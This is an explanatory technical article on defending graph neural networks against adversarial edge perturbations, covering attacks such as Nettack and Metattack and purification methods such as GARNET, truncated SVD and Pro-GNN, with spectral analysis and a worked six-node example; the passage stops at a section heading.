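# Graph purification by nearest-neighbour rebuilding and spectral edge pruning: how it works and how robust it is

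## Attacks on graph edges and the idea of cleaning the graph first

Graph purification defends a graph neural network (GNN) against tampering with its data. A GNN is a model that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network or accounts in a social network, by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. This mixing makes GNNs accurate but also fragile, because an attacker can change which features are mixed by adding or deleting a few edges. In purification, the defender first changes the graph to remove the effect of an attack, then trains an ordinary GNN on the result.

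The main alternative is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked graphs. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this gives one model two conflicting goals, since making it more resistant to attack usually reduces its accuracy on clean data. With a separate purifier, the classifier can be trained mainly for accuracy.

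### One layer of a graph neural network

In node classification, a model is given a single graph, a feature vector for every node and class labels for a few of the nodes, and has to predict the remaining labels. In Cora, a citation graph used in nearly every study of the subject, the nodes are papers, the features record which words a paper contains, and the class is the paper's topic. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise.

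The usual test model is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Thomas Kipf and Max Welling. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, write one of its layers as

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \tilde A=A+I.$$

Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the current description of node $i$, and $H^{(0)}$ contains the raw features. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives each node an edge to itself, so that it keeps some of its own information. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees $\tilde d_i$, counting self-loops. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer takes a weighted sum over neighbours, in which the edge between $i$ and $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$. Most experiments stack two layers, so a node's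 prediction depends on everything within two steps of it.

A six-node graph is enough to show the damage from one false edge. Nodes a, b and c form a triangle, as do d, e and f. Each triangle is a separate class, and one true edge, c–d, links them. The attacker adds the edge a–f.

Suppose a single feature equals +1 on a, b and c and −1 on d, e and f, ignoring $W$ and $\sigma$. In the clean graph, one layer gives node a 1/3 from itself, 1/3 from b and 0.29 from c, for a total of 0.96. The attack raises the degrees of a and f and adds a negative term from f, so a's value falls to 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.54. After a second layer, the value is 0.80 in the clean graph and 0.40 in the attacked one, so one edge has halved the evidence that a belongs to its own class. The sign flips when the evidence is weaker to begin with. If a's own feature is 0, b and c carry +0.4 and f carries −1, a single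 layer gives a +0.25 without the false edge and −0.03 with it.

Real graphs behave similarly. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks against a GCN on Cora, allowing each attack to change one edge per target node. The GCN had classified every target correctly beforehand. The attacks made it misclassify 26 to 32 percent of the targets when the trained model stayed fixed, and 29 to 33 percent when it was retrained on the altered graph. A naive attack that picks edges from node degrees and features reached 13 and 15 percent, respectively. These rates don't represent an average node, because the 50 targets in each run included ten that the model had only just classified correctly and another ten that were the best-connected nodes. Predictions for well-connected nodes are hard to change, since one false neighbour has little effect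 among many true ones.

### What an attacker may do, and what the attacks optimise

The two conditions in that experiment have names. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, and the model's weights $\theta$ stay as they were. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, express poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

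$$\max_{\|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X),y\big).$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the attacker's version of the adjacency matrix (no longer the matrix with self-loops), $X$ the features and $y$ the labels. The attacker looks for the graph on which the model does worst after training on that same graph. For evasion, $\theta^*$ is learned from the clean graph instead. The perturbation budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of edges the attacker may add or delete, and the factor 2 accounts for each undirected edge filling two entries of the matrix. Studies usually state the budget as a share of all edges for attacks on the whole graph, and relative to the node's degree for attacks on a single node.

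Attackers also differ in what they know. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Mujkanovic and colleagues use a strict version, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights, the data and every defensive step. Most papers that propose a defence have tested it with something weaker, typically edges chosen to fool an undefended GCN and then reused against the defended one. Passing such a test shows only that the defence can suppress the changes that particular attack makes. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack can leave that bound far above the true value.

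Four attacks recur in the experiments on purification. Nettack, from the 2018 paper by Zügner and colleagues, attacks one target node at a time. It trains a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity, then repeatedly makes the single change that most raises the score of the best wrong class relative to the target's current class, skipping changes that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution. When the number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two, Nettack cut the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90 percent to 1 percent on Cora-ML, a version of Cora.

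Metattack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), tries to lower a model's accuracy over the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and backpropagates through the training run to compute the gradient of the loss after training with respect to each possible edge. It then flips the edge with the largest estimated effect and repeats the process. Changing 5 percent of the edges raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6 to 24.5 percent on Cora-ML and from 6.4 to 22.5 percent on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs.

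An attack that keeps a gradient for every pair of nodes needs too much memory on large graphs. For a citation graph of 169,000 nodes, the dense adjacency matrix alone takes about 115 gigabytes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by working on a random block of node pairs at a time. Its PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) gives each pair in the block a probability of being flipped and adjusts the probabilities to increase the attacker's loss, while keeping the expected number of flips within the budget. It keeps the promising pairs, resamples the rest, and finally samples the flips from the probabilities. GR-BCD, the greedy variant, uses no probabilities and directly flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block. Both use losses that avoid using flips on nodes the model already misclassifies. On a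 product graph of 2.4 million nodes, changing roughly 2 percent of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60 percent, about the level of a model that does not use edges. The paper concentrates on evasion. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends PR-BCD to poisoning by taking gradients through training, as Metattack does.

Zügner and Günnemann found that 71 percent of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were new edges between different classes and another 9 percent were new edges within a class. The remaining fifth were deletions. A defence that can only delete edges can therefore, in principle, undo most of the attack. Finding the right edges is harder, because the inserted edges did not stand out clearly by the degrees of their endpoints, by the distance between those endpoints before the attack or by their centrality in the network. Joining different classes is also not enough to explain the harm.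 With the same budget, a baseline that used every true label to delete edges within classes and add edges between them raised the GCN's error to only 18.0 percent.

The second finding came from swapping graphs and weights after an attack on a quarter of the edges. A GCN trained on the clean graph still reached 83 percent accuracy on the poisoned graph, while one trained on the poisoned graph reached only 52 percent on the clean graph. This kind of poisoning does most of its harm through the learned weights, so a purifier has to clean the graph before training.

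### Homophily, the Laplacian and effective resistance

Cleaning a graph requires an assumption about what a clean graph looks like. The most common one is homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class. Citation graphs are homophilous because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so an edge between nodes of different classes is suspicious. Such edges are normal in heterophilous graphs, where edges tend to join nodes of different classes. Ngo and colleagues use two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, alongside their citation graphs.

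The Laplacian puts a number on how well a pattern fits a graph. It is the matrix $L=D-A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees (without self-loops this time). For any assignment of a number $x_i$ to each node,

$$x^\top Lx=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. The sum is small when neighbours have similar values, so small means smooth and large means rough. Take the pattern with +1 on a, b, c and −1 on d, e, f. In the clean six-node graph only c–d joins unequal values and the sum is 4. The false edge a–f doubles it to 8.

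Nodes with many edges dominate this sum. The normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}}=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, corrects for that by comparing $x_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ with $x_j/\sqrt{d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. The matrix in the GCN layer formula equals the identity minus the normalised Laplacian of the graph with self-loops, so each layer preserves the smoothest patterns and shrinks the rougher ones.

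The eigenvectors of a graph's Laplacian are basic patterns of values over its nodes, and each eigenvalue measures how rough its pattern is. For the clean six-node graph, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The first pattern is constant over all nodes. The second takes the values 0.46, 0.46, 0.26, −0.26, −0.46 and −0.46 from a to f, decreasing from one triangle to the other and changing sign across the bridge between them. In the roughest pattern, c and d have opposite signs, and each also has the opposite sign to the other two nodes in its triangle. Eigenvectors with low eigenvalues describe the graph's broad layout, and those with high eigenvalues describe its local irregularities.

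Effective resistance turns this into a distance between nodes. Replace every edge with a one-ohm resistor and measure the resistance between two nodes. Many short routes make it low, a single long route makes it high. In the clean example:

- **Across a triangle edge such as a–b** the direct route of 1 ohm runs in parallel with a route of 2 ohms through c, which gives $(1\times2)/(1+2)=2/3$.
- **Across c–d** there is only one route, so the resistance is 1.
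- **Between a and f** the current crosses one triangle, the bridge and the other triangle, so the resistance is $2/3+1+2/3=7/3$.

The attacker has joined two nodes that were as far apart as any pair in the graph. The same numbers come out of the eigenvectors. If $u_k$ is the unit-length eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, then

$$R(i,j)=\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{\big(u_k(i)-u_k(j)\big)^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

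Dividing by $\lambda_k$ gives more weight to the smooth patterns. Between a and f, the second eigenvector alone contributes 1.97 of the total 2.33, so a few low eigenvectors can approximate distances in the whole graph fairly well. But these figures describe the clean graph, and the defender has only the observed graph, which may already contain the attacker's changes. In that graph, the edge a–f is itself a short route between the triangles.

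### The first purifiers

The earliest defences mostly avoided the problem by using node features, which many attacks do not change. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, noticed that attacks add edges more often than they remove them, and that the new edges tend to connect nodes with different features. In one case, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours by adding edges to two papers that shared no words with it and removing an edge to one that shared some.

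Their first experiment let the GCN learn a weight for each edge. An attacked node that the model had misclassified with confidence 0.998 came back to its correct class with confidence 0.912, and the edges with little feature overlap had mostly received low weights. That suggested a shortcut, now known as GCN-Jaccard. For two nodes $u$ and $v$ with yes-or-no features, compute the Jaccard similarity

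$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the features both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that only one of them has. Delete every edge whose score is zero, then train as usual. In the six-node graph this removes a–f if a and f have no word in common, and spares c–d if c and d share even one.

On clean data, pruning lowered accuracy on Cora-ML only from 80.9 to 80.7 percent. Among 40 nodes attacked by Nettack, it raised the share classified correctly from 2.5 to 60 percent. But Nettack was not designed to account for the pruning. An attacker who knows the rule can restrict the search to nodes that share a word with the target, and Mujkanovic and colleagues point out this weakness in defences that filter edges by a single property. The rule also relies on homophily, and it cannot be used on a graph without node features, such as PolBlogs.

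Later purifiers also used the graph's structure. *GRD-GNN* combines feature similarity with the number of neighbours two nodes share, and it adds helpful edges as well as deleting suspicious ones. The number of shared neighbours alone can't always distinguish true edges from false ones. In the six-node graph, it is zero for both the false edge between a and f and the true bridge between c and d. Another approach, truncated singular value decomposition, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation.

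Pro-GNN gave up fixed rules and made the graph itself something to learn. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, look for a new adjacency matrix $S$, with entries between 0 and 1, together with the GNN's weights $\theta$, by minimising

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat LX)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S).$$

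Here $A$ is the observed graph, and the first term keeps $S$ close to it. The second term penalises the sum of the entries of $S$, which favours few edges, and the third penalises the sum of its singular values, which favours a matrix of low rank. The fourth is the roughness measure from above, applied to the node features with the normalised Laplacian $\hat L$ of the new graph. It grows when $S$ links nodes with different features. The last term is the ordinary training loss, and the Greek letters set the relative weights of the terms.

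The algorithm alternates between updating the graph $S$ and training the GNN. Each update takes a gradient step on $S$, shrinks its singular values and then its entries, makes the matrix symmetric and clips its entries to the range from 0 to 1. The GNN then trains for a few steps on the new graph.

Jin and colleagues tested this against Metattack. With 25 percent of Cora's edges changed, a plain GCN reached 47.5 percent accuracy, GCN-Jaccard 60.8 percent and Pro-GNN 69.7 percent. A GCN that discards all edges and uses only the features scored 62.1 percent. At this level of poisoning, pruning by Jaccard similarity therefore did slightly worse than using no graph at all, while Pro-GNN still extracted useful information from the edges.

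Jin and colleagues also tried cleaning the graph first, with the same penalties, and training the model afterwards. That version held up well under heavy attack but failed to defend against light attack, which they take as evidence for learning the graph and the model together. Learning them together takes more computation, however. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GARNET*, object that Pro-GNN and the low-rank methods use dense matrices during training, which rules out large graphs. They also object that keeping so few singular components removes true structure along with the attack.

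### Two ways to use a nearest-neighbour graph

The two methods worked out in most detail since then go back to cleaning the graph before training. Both build a kNN graph, which joins each node to its $k$ nearest nodes under a chosen distance, but they use it differently.

GARNET, the method of Deng and colleagues, uses the observed graph only to compute a set of coordinates for each node, then discards it. The coordinates are based on the lowest eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, on the grounds that attacks hardly disturb these. GARNET builds a kNN graph from the coordinates, prunes the edges that contribute least to explaining them, and trains an ordinary GNN on the result. The edge a–f can reappear only if a and f are close enough in the coordinates for the kNN step to join them. The same condition applies to true edges such as c–d, so they can be lost too.

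Wang's *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) deletes edges from the observed graph, using the kNN graph only to help decide which ones. Each observed edge gets a Spade score, adapted from a robustness measure in *SPADE* (2021). The score is high when two nodes adjacent in the input lie far apart in a trained model's output. The method removes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores, and gives the pruned graph to the GNN. It adds no edges, so it cannot restore one that the attacker deleted, and it keeps a false edge whenever enough true edges score higher.

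## The spectral embedding and what survives an attack

GARNET replaces the observed graph with coordinates computed from it, so it works only if the attack leaves those coordinates roughly unchanged. Deng and colleagues take this premise from earlier work on Nettack. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues compared the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after an attack and found that mainly the small ones had changed.

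### Truncated SVD

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple layers,

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of unit length. Layers with large singular values $\sigma_i$ describe broad patterns of connection, and those with small values fill in the detail. For an undirected graph, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues of $A$.

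Entezari and colleagues expected Nettack to affect the small singular values because it touches so few nodes. They plotted a graph's singular values before and after an attack on one target. The two curves nearly coincided at the large end and separated at the small end, and plots for other attacks looked the same. They compared the singular values only by eye and did not compare the singular vectors.

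A short calculation supports it. If the attacker flips $n$ edges, all at the target node, the matrix of changes describes a star, whose largest singular value is $\sqrt n$. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree $d$ plus two, which makes this value $\sqrt{d+2}$. Entezari and colleagues propose keeping only the $r$ largest layers of the observed matrix, with $r$ small enough that $\sigma_r>\sqrt{d+2}$ for nearly every node. The attack should then fall among the discarded layers. With $r=10$, they estimate that only 0.13 percent of nodes in CiteSeer (another citation graph), 0.19 percent in Cora-ML and 0.37 percent in PolBlogs have a degree too high to meet this condition.

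The truncated SVD defence retrains the GCN on this rank-$r$ matrix, which is the closest rank-$r$ matrix to the observed one. Entezari and colleagues let Nettack change both edges and features, and truncated both the adjacency and feature matrices. They tried ranks 5, 10, 15 and 50, and rank 10 worked best on all three graphs. The table gives the percentage of target nodes classified correctly, with 40 targets in each of five random splits.

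| | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| GCN, after Nettack | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| GCN with rank 10, clean graph | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| GCN with rank 10, after Nettack | 64 | 59 | 62 |

The defence clearly works against this attack, but the calculation behind it does not guarantee success, because it compares the sizes of the layers and ignores their directions. In the six-node graph, a rank-2 approximation raises the weight of the false edge a–f from 1 to 1.04 and cuts the true edge a–b to 0.39. Comparing sizes alone would predict that a–f is removed, since its size is 1 and the two largest singular values of the observed adjacency matrix are 2.73 and 2. The false edge survives because it completes a square, a–c–d–f, and the second layer is a pattern of alternating signs around that square.

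The calculation is more reliable on a large graph, where most of Nettack's targets have few neighbours and contribute little to the leading layers. It is least reliable for nodes with many neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues observe that the leading eigenvectors of $A$ usually have a few large entries, most likely at high-degree nodes, and that a false edge between such nodes can remain after the truncation.

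Truncated SVD also produces dense matrices and loses structure, the two drawbacks that Deng and colleagues object to. A sum of ten or fifty layers rarely has entries that are exactly zero, so the purified "graph" joins almost every pair of nodes, some with negative weights. PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 nodes, has 44,324 edges, but its low-rank matrix has 389 million entries. One of the two GNNs that Deng and colleagues paired with truncated SVD ran out of GPU memory on PubMed.

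These methods lose structure because they usually keep only about 50 singular components, as computing many is computationally demanding. The clean Cora matrix has a rank many times higher. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on clean Cora rose substantially as they kept more components. With 50, a GCN reached 73.9 percent, against 81.4 percent on the original graph. *PEANUT* (2026), which introduces an attack that aligns perturbations with eigenvectors, reports that truncated SVD failed to filter out the perturbation on Cora and that accuracy fell much further at very low ranks.

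### The weighted spectral embedding

GARNET keeps the leading components but never multiplies them out into a full matrix. Let $\lambda_1\le\dots\le\lambda_r$ be the $r$ smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian $L_{\text{norm}}$, with unit eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_r$. The weighted spectral embedding is the matrix

$$V=\left[\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\,v_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\,v_r\right].$$

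Row $i$ of $V$ gives the $r$ coordinates of node $i$. For PubMed with $r=50$, $V$ has about a million entries instead of 389 million.

The weights tie $V$ to truncated SVD. Write $A_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ for the normalised adjacency matrix. Since $A_{\text{norm}}=I-L_{\text{norm}}$, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the Laplacian corresponds to an eigenvalue $\mu_i=1-\lambda_i$ of $A_{\text{norm}}$. Multiplying out gives

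$$VV^\top=\sum_{i=1}^{r}|1-\lambda_i|\,v_iv_i^\top=\sum_{i=1}^{r}|\mu_i|\,v_iv_i^\top.$$

Suppose the $r$ eigenvalues of $A_{\text{norm}}$ with the largest absolute values are all non-negative. They are then also its $r$ largest eigenvalues, which $V$ uses, and each equals the corresponding singular value. The sum is therefore the rank-$r$ truncated SVD of $A_{\text{norm}}$, and the inner product of two nodes' rows in $V$ is their entry in the low-rank matrix.

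Without that condition, the two methods keep different components. Truncated SVD ranks components by absolute value, so it keeps those with strongly negative eigenvalues, while $V$ starts from the smoothest patterns and reaches the negative eigenvalues last. If $r$ is large enough to include components with $\lambda_i>1$, taking the absolute value also gives them the wrong sign. Negative eigenvalues belong to patterns in which neighbours tend to have opposite values. A bipartite graph, whose edges all run between two groups, has an eigenvalue $-\mu$ for every $\mu$, so half of its components are of this kind. In a strongly heterophilous graph, such patterns may carry much of the information about classes, and $V$ leaves them out.

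Adding the edge a–f to the six-node graph breaks the condition. For the clean graph, the eigenvalues of $A_{\text{norm}}$ are 1, 0.80, −0.17, −0.50, −0.50 and −0.63, and the condition holds for $r=2$. After the attack they are 1, 0.58, 0, −0.33, −0.58 and −0.67. Rank-2 truncated SVD now keeps the −0.67 component, which is again the alternating square, and the entry for a–f rises from 0.33 to 0.35. $VV^\top$ keeps the 0.58 component instead and reduces the entry to 0.12, the same as for a and d, which have no edge. Using $VV^\top$ instead of truncated SVD therefore helps here, but it also reduces the entry for the true bridge c–d to 0.12.

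### How many components to keep

Deng and colleagues set $r$ to about ten times the number of classes. They use 50 for their four smaller graphs, which have between three and seven classes, and 500 for two large graphs, which have 40 and 47 classes.

A graph made of $c$ separate pieces has $c$ eigenvalues equal to zero, because a pattern that is constant on one piece (after allowing for degree) and zero elsewhere has no roughness. Adding a few edges between the pieces raises these eigenvalues slightly but leaves a wide gap before the next one. The number of eigenvalues below this eigengap indicates the number of clusters. In the clean six-node graph, the normalised Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63, so the gap comes after the second, which matches the graph's two triangles. If classes roughly match clusters, $10c$ components should be enough to include everything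 below the gap.

If the gap comes after about $c$ components, a cut at $10c$ includes the gap but falls well beyond it, where neighbouring eigenvalues may be close together. The weights do little to reduce the influence of the extra components, since an eigenvalue of 0.2 still gets a weight of 0.89.

Deng and colleagues also argue that a larger $r$ recovers the graph more accurately. With every component and suitable scaling, distances between rows would equal the effective resistances of the original graph. Their argument holds if the eigenvectors come from the clean graph, but the defender has only those of the observed graph, so recovering that graph more accurately also recovers the attacker's edges. In a paper on privacy, *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology*, Nguyen-Cong, Hy and Dinh (2026) show that under a spectral-gap assumption, an outsider who sees enough of the lowest eigenvectors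 can feasibly reconstruct the edges. An embedding that detailed would also preserve the attacker's edges.

### How far an attack can turn the leading eigenvectors

Entezari and colleagues compared singular values of $A$, but GARNET's embedding $V$ depends on eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$, so their result is not enough to support GARNET. An attack can change these eigenvectors without changing the singular values. For example, if an attacker swaps two nodes' neighbours, every singular value is unchanged, but the two nodes trade places in the embedding.

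The evidence on Metattack has a similar limit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) reports that the rank of the adjacency matrix tends to rise when Metattack changes between 5 and 25 percent of the edges. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so it rises even when a zero singular value becomes only slightly positive, and the increase doesn't show whether the leading components changed.

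The standard tool for eigenvectors is a theorem that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970. It concerns the whole space spanned by a group of eigenvectors, because single eigenvectors have an arbitrary sign, and those with equal eigenvalues can rotate freely among themselves. The principal angles between two such spaces measure how far one has turned from the other. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form. Let $E$ be the difference between the normalised Laplacians of the clean and the attacked graph, and $\Theta$ the diagonal matrix of principal angles between their $r$ lowest eigenvectors. Then

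$$\|\sin\Theta\|_F\ \le\ \frac{2\min\left(\sqrt r\,\|E\|_{\text{op}},\ \|E\|_F\right)}{\lambda_{r+1}-\lambda_r}.$$

Here $\|E\|_{\text{op}}$ is the largest singular value of $E$, and $\|E\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the original theorem, the denominator contains a gap between an eigenvalue of one matrix and an eigenvalue of the other. The variant needs the eigenvalue gap of only one matrix, which can be either of the two, so a defender can use the gap of the observed graph.

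The gap matters because a perturbation mixes eigenvectors. To a first approximation, the share of $v_j$ that mixes into $v_k$ is $v_j^\top Ev_k/(\lambda_k-\lambda_j)$, so eigenvectors with close eigenvalues mix more easily. Mixing among the $r$ retained vectors does little harm because it mostly rotates the coordinates. The harm comes from mixing between retained and discarded vectors.

This makes the choice of $r$ important for stability. Cora's largest connected component has 2,485 nodes and therefore 2,485 eigenvalues between 0 and 2. If evenly spaced, they would be 0.0008 apart. A single false edge between nodes of average degree gives $E$ an entry of roughly 0.2. Unless the cut falls at a large gap, the bound is then far above its largest meaningful value, so the theorem does not guarantee that the eigenvectors are stable, though they may be.

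#### The six-node graph

By adding the edge a–f, the attacker doubles the number of edges between the triangles and raises the second eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian from 0.205 to 0.423. This eigenvalue measures how hard it is to separate the graph into two parts.

The eigenvector moves less. Its entries, in order from a to f, change from (0.45, 0.45, 0.32, −0.32, −0.45, −0.45) to (0.35, 0.50, 0.35, −0.35, −0.50, −0.35), a rotation of about 9 degrees. Every entry keeps its sign, so the eigenvector still separates the two triangles. The bound is much larger than the actual change. With $r=2$, the gap is 0.96 and $\|E\|_{\text{op}}$ is 0.37, so the bound allows $\|\sin\Theta\|_F$ to reach 1.09 out of a possible 1.41, while the true value is 0.18.

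Distances in the embedding change more than you would expect from the angle, because the weights depend on the eigenvalues. With two components, the distance between a and f falls from 0.79 to 0.54, and the distance between c and d falls from 0.57 to 0.54. The false edge and the true bridge now have exactly the same length, because swapping a with c and f with d leaves the observed graph unchanged and turns one edge into the other. A defender can't distinguish them with any score computed from the edges alone, and would need features or labels.

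#### Larger graphs

A similar calculation shows when a large graph is safer. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) estimates how one edge flip changes the eigenvalues by rewriting the problem as $Lu=\lambda Du$, with $L=D-A$. If $u$ is scaled so that $u^\top Du=1$, adding an edge between $i$ and $j$ changes $\lambda$ by approximately

$$(u_i-u_j)^2-\lambda\,(u_i^2+u_j^2).$$

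In a graph with $m$ edges and two well-connected halves of equal size, the entries of the second eigenvector are close to $\pm1/\sqrt{2m}$, so a false edge between the halves raises the second eigenvalue by about $2/m$. If the graph has 5,069 edges, as Cora does, the increase is about 0.0004. Five such edges, a typical Nettack budget, add about 0.002, which is negligible if the gap is wide.

The budget of an attack on the whole graph, by contrast, grows with $m$. If the attacker adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all edges and places them all across the same divide, the eigenvalue rises by about $2\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the graph. At 20 percent, a budget often used in experiments with Metattack, the rise is about 0.4. Real attacks spread their edges over many pairs of classes, so the effect on any one pattern should be smaller. Still, the argument that relies on the attack being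 small applies much better to Nettack than to Metattack.

The size of the graph also doesn't protect small groups on its periphery. If a triangle hangs from a large network by one edge, its degrees sum to 7, and the pattern that singles it out has a roughness of about 1/7, or 0.14. A second edge between the triangle and the network raises that to about 2/8, or 0.25, however many other nodes there are. Sparse networks can have many such groups. Their patterns have low eigenvalues, so they are candidates for $V$, and an attacker can disturb them one edge at a time.

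#### Measurements on real attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues provide the most direct check on the original observation that attacks mainly change the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. They plotted the singular values before and after attacks that changed 7.5 percent of the edges. Attacks designed against truncated SVD changed the large singular values strongly, and changed the small ones less than attacks on an undefended GCN did. Some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the large values. The concentration in small singular values is therefore specific to certain attacks, and an attacker can avoid it.

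Entezari and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that an attack on the leading components would be detectable, because their own attack of this kind, LowBlow, visibly altered the degree distribution. Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that a defender who has never seen the clean graph has no obvious way to use such a change as evidence of an attack.

These results concern the plain adjacency matrix, where high-degree nodes dominate. Normalisation reduces the influence of those nodes, so the weak points of GARNET's embedding probably lie elsewhere, at thin cuts like the one in the six-node graph. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, attack the normalised spectrum directly. Their method, SPAC, looks for the edge changes that most increase

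$$\|\Lambda-\Lambda'\|_2,$$

the distance between the lists of normalised-Laplacian eigenvalues before and after the attack. For the false edge a–f this distance is 0.33, and the second eigenvalue contributes the most. To save time on large graphs, SPAC uses only the smallest and largest eigenvalues. It needs no access to the victim model, and Lin and colleagues report that it damages GCNs in both evasion and poisoning. An attacker can thus aim at the spectrum behind $V$ without knowing anything about the defence.

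The embedding depends on eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) comes closer to measuring how an attack changes it. The paper studies models that represent a graph by the leading components of $A_{\text{norm}}$, treats that small space as a fragile bottleneck, and analyses attacks through the principal angles between its clean and perturbed versions. The same measurement for GARNET would compare the spaces spanned by the 50 lowest eigenvectors of Cora before and after Nettack and Metattack. This takes little computation on a graph of that size, but published comparisons for these attacks have mostly covered only singular values and rank.

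## Building the nearest-neighbour graph

GARNET builds the base graph by joining each node to its $k$ nearest nodes, measured by Euclidean distance between rows of the embedding $V$. A later step prunes this graph.

### Choosing neighbours

Nearest-neighbour relations are not always mutual. A node at the rim of a cluster may have a central node among its $k$ nearest, while the central node has $k$ others that are closer. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes two ways to build an undirected graph from these relations. The ordinary kNN graph connects two nodes if either is among the other's $k$ nearest, so every node has at least $k$ neighbours. The mutual kNN graph connects them only if each is among the other's $k$ nearest, so every node has at most $k$ neighbours. GARNET's description fits the ordinary version. This helps the attacker, because a false edge returns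 if just one endpoint is among the other's $k$ nearest. The mutual version is stricter but can leave peripheral nodes with no neighbours.

In the attacked six-node graph, with two coordinates per node, nodes a and c have identical coordinates and b lies 0.14 from both. From a, nodes d and f are both 0.54 away and e is 0.65 away. With $k=2$, the rebuilt graph connects every node to the other two members of its triangle. This removes the false edge a–f, but also the true bridge c–d, which splits the graph in two. With $k=3$, every node also gets one neighbour from the other triangle. For a, nodes d and f are tied as the nearest. Depending on how the software breaks the tie, a's third neighbour is either f, which restores the false edge, or d, which adds an edge that was in neither the clean nor the attacked graph.

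Von Luxburg warns that kNN graphs can break up in this way when dense groups lie far apart. To keep them connected, $k$ should grow roughly like $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, although the theory holds only in the limit of large samples. For Cora, $\log n$ is about 8. Deng and colleagues use much larger values, 30 on Cora and 50 on their other graphs, because they treat the base graph's edges as candidates for pruning. On Cora this gives at least 37,275 edges, more than seven times the 5,069 in the clean graph.

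Even 50 nearest neighbours can be too few for a well-connected node. In the Nettack experiments on Squirrel, the target nodes had between 20 and 140 neighbours. If a node has 140 neighbours, at most 50 of them can be on its nearest-neighbour list. Each of the other 90 edges returns only if the node at the other end has this node on its own list.

Deng and colleagues varied $k$ from 10 to 100 and found that accuracy under attack changed little, with the best results usually between 30 and 80. They conclude that a $k$ of 10 or more already captures most of the clean edges. Pruning could also explain why accuracy changed so little, since it can discard many of the edges that a larger $k$ adds. Counting the clean edges in the base graph at each $k$ would distinguish the two explanations.

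### Approximate search

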